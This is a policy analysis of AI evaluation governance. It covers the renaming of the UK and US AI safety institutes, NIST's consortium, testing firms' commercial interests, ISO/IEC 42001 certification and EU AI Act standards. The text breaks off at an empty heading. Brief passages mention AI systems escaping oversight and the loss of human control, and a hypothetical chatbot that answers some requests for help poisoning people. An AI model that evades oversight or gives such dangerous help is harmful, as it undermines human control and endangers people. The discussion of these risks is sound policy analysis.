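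Other organisations had asked for something closer to this. In March 2025, Wagner (2025), writing for the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a benchmark, urged the White House to "cultivate an ecosystem of independent AI benchmarking organizations" and to set up a government hub for benchmarking. The plan also uses the word "ecosystem", but the word is common in policy documents, and British officials were already planning an "AI assurance ecosystem" in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large AI developers, also asked for more government capacity to test models, partly to keep track of foreign ones. Testing companies were therefore only some of the plan's possible sources.

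The next apparent match is Scale's proposal of May 2026, though only the timing suggests that it influenced policy. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. He signed it thirteen days after Scale published its proposal, which had also asked for access before release. But Scale acknowledged that several such agreements already existed, and the new models' hacking abilities had given officials a reason to act without any company's advice.

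Scale is open about its commercial interest in some of these requests. In a response to Kratsios's office on science policy, written around the end of 2025, it said it had concentrated on the questions "most relevant to our business model". It asked for federal money for shared benchmarks and test facilities, quicker research partnerships, and rules letting private firms sell what they develop in those partnerships. NIST's platform, opened some months later, provides shared testing of this general kind, but apart from the timing, nothing connects it to Scale's request. The platform may also compete with Scale.

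By autumn 2026 the debate had shifted to who should count as an independent evaluator. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and each such law would create customers for testing companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics in Washington have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement with many members who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Commercial firms without those ties may benefit.

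At the end of September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, which the vice president presented as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, soon objected in *Fortune* that the accord had a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells the accredited assurance she was discussing, as *Fortune* disclosed.

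Safety institutes now describe outside evaluators in terms similar to Scale's. In July 2026, their international network published advice calling these evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" (NAAIMES, 2026). Scale had called them the backbone two months earlier, but in 2023 the British institute had already promised to leave room for private evaluators and linked safety work to adoption.

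None of this settles who should pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors the developers choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators so that they would not have to rely on the companies they assess. Scale's plan also takes the choice of risks away from developers, but it leaves open whether Scale, which is 49% owned by a developer, should run the tests.

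## Britain and the United States take "safety" out of their institutes' names

In February 2025, the same month the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator, the British government removed "safety" from its institute's name. The American government did the same in June. Britain also did not give its institute more everyday harms to test for. Both choices suggest that Britain was not simply widening "AI safety" to include product checks, though the American case is more mixed.

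### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would study crimes involving AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

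This narrowed the institute's subject without confining it to catastrophes. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described attackers who used a live deepfake to pose as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. Such a crime is serious, but it does far less damage than the harms that worried the governments at Bletchley, and criminals can commit it without the most capable models.

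The press release's examples leave out loss of human control, but Kyle said in the speech that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, missed this when it argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. An AI system that escapes oversight can cause harm that nobody intended. The British government went further in October 2026, when it said it would consider covering loss of control in its cyber security legislation (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

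### Had bias ever been a priority?

Kyle gave two accounts of the change that were not entirely consistent. In Munich he announced a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament headed "AI Security Institute", he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that the work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that its focus had been on security from the start.

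This is wrong as an account of the original plan. The UK government included biased outputs among the institute's priorities in 2023. The remit still covered wider effects on society when Kyle spoke, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Kyle's description fits the institute's early testing much better than it fits the original plan. The evaluations that the institute reported in May 2024 did not cover bias. Kyle dropped bias as a stated priority, then described the tests as if they had been the whole plan.

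He also chose his words carefully in Munich, saying that the staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. Under the founding paper, their job was to evaluate models for biased outputs, not to settle that question for the country. But anyone who evaluates models for bias first has to adopt some definition of it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit exclusion of bias in AI applications. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had any plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, feared that ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety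 Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' own weaknesses could endanger national security.

Kyle (2025) in effect answered Birtwistle in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which he said "ensures we're adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy". That is a weak answer to someone worried about a biased recruitment tool, because a company that doesn't want its tool checked doesn't have to buy assurance. The institute couldn't have forced a check either, since it was never a regulator, but Britain did give up the promise of public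 research on bias by its best-funded AI testers.

The letter is the clearest evidence that British ministers saw frontier testing and product checking as separate jobs. They gave the first to the institute and the second to the assurance team. They now used "security" for severe risks from frontier models and kept "safely" for the adoption of ordinary products, the reverse of what someone who had learned the phrase "AI safety" from the Bletchley summit would have expected.

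### Why Britain made the change

No testing company appears in the government's announcement. The only AI company named in it, Anthropic, had signed a separate agreement about using AI in public services. Kyle's reasons were national security, the economic benefits of trust in AI, and what "most people would expect" such an institute to do.

Another reason, the Center for AI Policy suggested, was that some people had come to think of "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan issue. If so, the wider meaning made the phrase easier to attack and gave governments a reason to drop it. Kyle never said this, but his insistence that the staff were not looking into freedom of speech suggests that he wanted to keep the institute out of that argument. Product QA was not part of this dispute, since few politicians object to checking whether a hospital's chatbot gives the right dose.

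### The British institute since then

The AI Security Institute has continued to research social effects. In October 2026 it was featuring a study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people, and it described its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes an agreement with the institute that includes research on how conversational AI deals with users in sensitive contexts. The institute's work, which in 2024 was narrower than its stated definition of safety, is now somewhat broader than its name suggests.

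The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the AI Security Institute page on the government's website. The institute's main weakness is that it cannot compel any company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. By 12 October it was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government.

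### The United States chooses "standards" and "innovation"

The American government seems to have considered keeping "safety" in the name. On 29 May 2025 the planned name was the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. The institute had narrowly avoided large cuts earlier that year.

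Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. He nevertheless kept national security as the centre's main subject for testing. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That list omits bias and loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for additions, but "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that evaluators expect and cannot yet show.

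The centre also became industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. This small office was to test companies' models for danger while also representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Unlike commercial testers, the centre doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, but its political superiors want those companies to succeed.

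Opinions differed on how much the US institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move from reducing long-term risk and serving public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). FedScoop also judged the main role "more or less the same". Carvao was right that the stated purpose changed, but the centre's later testing mostly supports the other two views.

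### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that these continued in updated form.

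The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. Evaluators would learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refused every question on the subject. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

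This is frontier testing by any definition. A hospital would want its chatbot tested with the safeguards on.

The agreements came shortly before President Trump's executive order on reviewing frontier models before release, and they gave the centre a ready way to carry out such reviews. The September request about British access shows that American agencies were reviewing models by then, but it is much less clear how much of that work the centre does and how much falls to security agencies. The administration has also not said how it will monitor the voluntary safety pact it asked companies to join that month, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November.

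### A small office without a permanent head

The centre's position is fragile. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it attention and money.

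The US centre needs more money: its budget is $10 million a year, the same as in its first months and about an eighth of the British institute's. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Scale had asked Congress in 2024 to put the centre into law, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was also asking policymakers to give it more money.

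The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. Either the centre never stopped completely or it has since resumed, because NIST now lists guidance on preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate models, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The guidance on incidents during training is more closely related to loss of control than Lutnick's three examples were.

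### "Super intelligence"

By late October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had said at the end of September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The federal government adopted the term, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). FedScoop used the centre's new name on 28 October when it reported the first benchmark from the agreement with Scale.

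NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that closely match those Lutnick announced, with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and fear of losing control of it is central to frontier risk. The government now applies the word to "commercial SI systems" of every kind, presumably including a bank's chatbot. The president has clearly widened a term from the frontier debate, though that term is "superintelligence" rather than "safety".

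### The consortium turns to measurement

In November 2023 NIST announced a companion to the American institute, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which outside organisations would help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. It launched with about 200 members and grew to more than 280. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption.

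NIST attributed the change to presidential policy, including a 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan. The plan had recommended using the consortium to develop a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Six task groups will do the work. The last column of this table is an interpretation.

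| Task group | Its work | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for deciding whether a system meets its design requirements and is sufficient for its intended use | Product QA |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in an existing NIST programme | Both |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, in order of priority | Both |
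| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Ways to handle misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can use language models | Mostly product QA |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Both |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared lessons on measurement and evaluation relevant to these risks | Frontier risk |

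The first group's remit nearly matches the definition of product quality assurance. Its members will prepare a "zero draft", as thorough as they can make it, and submit it to the private bodies that write standards. For the hospital's chatbot, such a standard might set out how to turn "answers questions about medicines" into checkable requirements, and how much evidence is needed to call the product good enough for the ward.

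The sixth group restarts the chemical and biological group that the consortium had under its old name. The fourth still covers bias. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence services, which wants language models that analysts can rely on. The group treats bias as a defect in a tool for a government customer, whereas the founding British paper treated it as a harm to society.

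### What members may say

Testing companies joined the consortium from the beginning. NIST's 2024 list includes Scale AI, Citadel AI and Robust Intelligence, whose testing tool the Japanese institute later studied. It also includes the auditing firms BABL AI and ORCAA; Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks; and the American arm of BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were members too.

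Organisations that work on frontier risk also joined the consortium, including Apollo Research, the non-profit evaluator METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Other members included Visa, Pfizer, the New York Public Library and a trade union institute. Because the membership was so mixed, it does not show that any one firm is good at testing, or that testing firms dominated the discussion. The consortium's early influence is also hard to trace because, as FedScoop noted, NIST shared no public record of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

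The new membership terms limit how a firm can publicize its membership. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, allow members to describe the consortium publicly only by using a fixed statement. A member may say that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science to promote "innovative and secure" AI, but must add that "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium" and endorses none. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST promises "appropriate action" against anyone who goes beyond these terms.

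A testing company that advertised its membership as proof of quality would therefore break its agreement. Even from the permitted statement, a careful buyer could tell that NIST has not checked the company's product. Membership also doesn't show that a company is more skilled than its competitors, since NIST screens applicants but accepts suitable ones on a first-come, first-served basis rather than ranking them by skill. The approved text doesn't include the word "safe", so a member can't use it to present product checks as government-backed AI safety.

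The rule restricts publicity, but firms can still shape the work. A company that helps draft the standard for "sufficient for its intended use" may later sell tests of whether systems meet it, with the advantage of having seen it early. NIST did not expect the groups to resume in earnest until August 2026, so it is too soon to tell whether testing firms will steer the drafts.

### The international network drops the word too

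Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They wanted "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to the network's mission statement (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Just over a year later they met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute, which became the network's coordinator, announced the new name on 8 December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

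DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute added that countries need shared ways to understand advanced AI in order to "build trust and support confident adoption". These are reasons to work on measurement, but they don't explain why the network dropped "safety", since measurement can serve safety. More likely, the network dropped the word because the British and American bodies already had. "Measurement" also suited members who disagreed about what safety covers, since Japan's institute could apply it to fairness and transparency while the American centre applied it to chemical weapons.

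The network's new name has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep frontier risk separate. "Safety" implies that someone might come to harm, whereas measurement can serve any purpose, including marketing. The word "advanced" still ties the network to the most capable systems. But when its members met again in Seoul in 2026, the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* again paired trust with adoption.

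### Security on one side, standards and innovation on the other

Officials in both countries now describe frontier testing mainly as a matter of security. They discuss general product measurement as assurance in Britain, and as standards, innovation and adoption in the United States. Britain also separated the organisations. The institute sits in the Cabinet Office, and the science department started the assurance programme and its innovation fund.

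The separation is less clear in the United States. NIST houses both the centre and the consortium, and the consortium's chemical and biological group works alongside the one drafting standards for ordinary products. The centre also does some work that resembles product checking. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, it supports the evaluation of AI that the government may buy. Officials there need to know whether a product has security flaws and also whether it does its job.

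Companies can still blur the two. When Microsoft announced its agreements with both institutes, it wrote that well-made tests show whether its systems are "working as intended". The next sentence said that testing helps it stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks. A customer could easily conclude that government scientists had checked the product for both, although the American agreements are about capabilities and risks that bear on national security. Kyle told his Munich audience that Britain would share the results of its security tests with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

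The renamings are evidence against the claim that the meaning of "AI safety" has steadily widened, at least in these two countries. They don't show that frontier work benefited from the narrower language. The American centre took on three more developers on its 2024 budget, and the British institute lost access to new models for 17 days under a name chosen to stress national security. The renamings affect testing companies more directly, because a company that wants to sell product checks as "AI safety" will find less official language to support it in London or Washington than in Singapore or Tokyo.

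## Standards and certificates: what they check

Companies that want outside backing for their AI can also buy a certificate. Several British firms now certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a buyer can't use it to judge how a particular model behaves. The European Union gives standards a bigger role, because its AI Act uses them to spell out what the law requires of risky products.

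### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, defines an AI management system as an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for handling AI. Senior managers must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide enough money and trained staff. The organisation must then assess its risks, choose measures to deal with them, and examine how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also keep records, monitor results, audit itself and correct failures. The same requirements apply to a company that builds chatbots and to a bank that only buys them.

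The organisation makes the most important choices itself. It decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets the criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists possible controls, meaning measures that change a risk. The organisation can leave some out if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability. It should have a process for several concerns, including safety, security, fairness, transparency and data quality. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. Like Singapore's self-set pass marks, this allows for products that need different limits.

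### How an audit proceeds

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. Under ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the certifier first works out how long the audit should take and chooses a team. The client has to say in advance if it wants to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access.

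The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors review the company's policies and procedures and look for gaps, according to *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba. In the second, they check whether the company does what its documents describe. Staff at the certifier then review the audit report and decide whether to issue a certificate. Later surveillance audits check that the company has maintained the system.

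Under the independence rules, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them something else, such as inspections.

Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. The team as a whole must know about risk assessment, bias and data quality. Auditors with this background should be able to judge whether a company tests its product regularly and acts on the results, but they may never have measured how much a model would help someone make a pathogen.

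ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The supplier of the hospital's chatbot could therefore advertise a certified management system but couldn't put a certification mark on the chatbot. A certifier may reuse the audit in a separate scheme for certifying products, but that scheme would have its own requirements.

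### A certified company with a dangerous chatbot

Suppose that supplier applies for a certificate. Its risk assessment lists wrong doses, leaked records and harmful requests from users. The supplier decides to accept wrong doses in up to 2% of answers, and each month it tests the chatbot with 300 medication questions. It rates harmful requests as a low risk because the users are hospital patients, and relies on the underlying model's safeguards to handle them. A manager approves these decisions and records the reasons.

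The auditors find the policy, the risk assessment and a year of test results. They also find minutes of a meeting where managers dealt with a month when the error rate reached 3%, so the company gets its certificate.

A testing company then sends the chatbot 1,000 requests for dangerous help, such as how to poison a relative without detection, and gets usable answers to 90 of them. The chatbot has failed badly, but the certifier may not have made a mistake. The supplier had a process for judging the risk and followed it, but judged the risk poorly.

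The certificate still has some value. The auditors could have objected if the supplier had given no reason for its rating or had ignored earlier complaints. Once the supplier learns of the failure, it has to find and correct the cause, and the auditors must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to weaknesses in the management system. A company with no such system might not record the result. But the hospital can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers.

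A frontier developer could hold the same certificate. The standard requires organisations to consider effects on society, which is broad enough to include catastrophic misuse, but each developer would decide how to assess that risk and how much of it to accept.

### From accreditor to certifier to company

On 17 November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first certifier accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (BSI 2025; BMTA 2026). The accreditation is to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the requirements specific to AI.

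UKAS reads BSI's paperwork and also watches certifiers at work. In 2025 it was running these "witnessed assessments" in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS reported that its first group of seven certifiers included Schellman, whose chief executive later asked who audits the AI auditors, and that 12 more organisations were applying.

In the hospital example, UKAS examines BSI, BSI examines the supplier's management, and the supplier tests the chatbot. UKAS and BSI don't test the chatbot themselves, but their checks make it more likely that the supplier ran its tests and that someone acted on the results.

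In announcing its accreditation, BSI raised the possibility of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors (a trade association republished the announcement as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*). The concern is reasonable, because anyone can offer to audit AI, but BSI has a commercial interest in buyers sharing it.

### "Safe" in the announcements

When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI, "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles". In April 2026, after certifying Sekuro, an Australian cyber security consultancy, BSI (2026) said the standard was "designed to ensure the safe, responsible and trustworthy use of AI".

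The standard's own scope is much more modest, covering how to set up, run and improve a management system. Its stated purpose is to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly, but the announcements use "ensure" instead of "help". BSI (2025) was more precise in a customer brochure, which says the certificate confirms "effective implementation" of the system. The announcements also go against ISO and IEC's own advice not to use "safe" as a label.

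Critics of commercial testing complain about this kind of relabelling. The accreditor, UKAS, went further than the certifier, BSI, by writing of safe systems rather than safe use. Neither announcement mentions frontier risk, so a minister is unlikely to read them as reassurance about biological weapons. A hospital's purchasing department could more easily conclude from them that someone has tested the chatbot.

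### The EU AI Act as product safety law

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described this system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses the same method for "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

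A standard gains legal force in four steps:

- the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it;
- their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it, the public comments and the national standards bodies vote;
- the Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal;
- from then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

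A standard with this effect is called a harmonised standard. Companies may ignore it, but then they have to show in some other way that they comply.

Conformity assessment is the check that a system complies with the law before it goes on sale. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants does this check itself. It reviews its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent "notified body", and AI inside a product such as a lift goes through the checks that already apply to lifts. The Act therefore creates less compulsory work for outside testers than one might expect from a product safety law.

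The Act also keeps "safety" fairly narrow. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights separately, so a biased ranking of job applicants can violate the law without being a safety failure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, set a more precise test for when AI counts as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product. Such AI must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. AI that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons other than safety does not qualify. Legislators wanted to keep too many systems from counting as high-risk and had no apparent interest in the debate about frontier risk. Even so, the amendment is one of the clearest official distinctions between safety and product quality assurance.

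### One finished standard and a long delay

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the same amendment postponed them. Its preamble cites late standards and delays in setting up national bodies and conformity checks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

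The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It sets out how companies should organise, document and control their work on high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says further standards will cover subjects including risk management, cyber security and logging. A draft on record keeping and documentation went out for comment in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Several standards may not arrive until April 2027, so the Commission has been preparing guidelines as a substitute, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

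Europe already had a management standard in ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled that it was unsuitable for the AI Act, partly because of how it defines risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and the organisation judges it against its own purposes. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, much as safety engineers do. A company could do an excellent job of managing the risk that its medical chatbot loses customers and still neglect the risk that it harms patients.

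ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are easy to confuse because both now carry the "EN" prefix. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, had signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit. CEN still adopted it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have the same legal effect as EN 18286, and a certificate against it does not show that a company complies with the Act.

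Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, attributes the delays partly to the committee's size and its need for consensus. The Commission had also asked for standards where there was "no existing state of the art". When Commission officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. That October, the standards bodies adopted a package of measures to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional.

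### Separate duties for the most capable models

The Act covers frontier risk in a different chapter. It regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The most capable general-purpose models are classed as having "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and evaluate them, including by attacking them.

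No harmonised standard sets out how AI developers should manage systemic risk, and the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC for standards covers only high-risk systems. Developers can instead follow a code of practice, under which they write a "Safety and Security Framework" describing how they will manage systemic risk. In this part of EU policy, "safety" mostly means preventing large-scale harm.

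The code resembles an ISO management standard in some respects. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which developers must decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the code names the kind of risk that developers must manage and requires them to test the model.

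The most disputed question while experts drafted the code was whether outsiders should do that testing. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, asked how the EU could exempt such models when it requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They argued that evaluators have a lot of freedom in choosing their methods, so a developer that tests its own model can steer the result. They wanted outside assessment unless a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor. The final code asks for outside evaluators but allows exceptions, including when a developer can't find a suitable one.

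| | Harms covered | What is checked | Who checks | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Those the organisation identifies | Its management of AI | A certifier | To reassure customers and partners |
| High-risk rules | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | The AI system and its provider's quality management | Usually the provider | To sell the system legally in the EU |
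| Systemic-risk duties | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | The model and its developer's risk management | The developer, often with outside evaluators | To show the AI Office that the developer complies |

Legislators delayed the product rules but not the frontier rules. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is therefore little sign that product standards have held back frontier regulation in Europe. The two may compete for staff, since the AI Office also monitors the work on standards, but the Commission's reply gives no figures that would settle this.

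### Who writes the standards?

JTC 21 includes people from companies, consultancies, public authorities, universities and civil society, but outsiders can't find out how many come from each. The committee's membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics.

The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group behind the complaint, which says that a few large companies dominate the work. But the questionnaire results are on a closed platform, and the Commission did not say how many experts had answered.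 "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients. Even an accurate count wouldn't measure influence, because a company can pay an expert to spend far more time on drafting than most charities can afford.

Some groups outside big business hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, and ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. These organisations still report that the length and cost of the process make it hard for them to take part.

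The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance properly, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

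None of the published figures separates testing companies and certifiers from the rest of industry. Testers and certifiers have an interest in standards that require frequent audits, while AI providers would usually prefer standards that are cheap to meet. Without a list of affiliations, nobody outside the committee can tell which group has had more success in getting the standards it wants.

### Does the system favour what is easy to audit?

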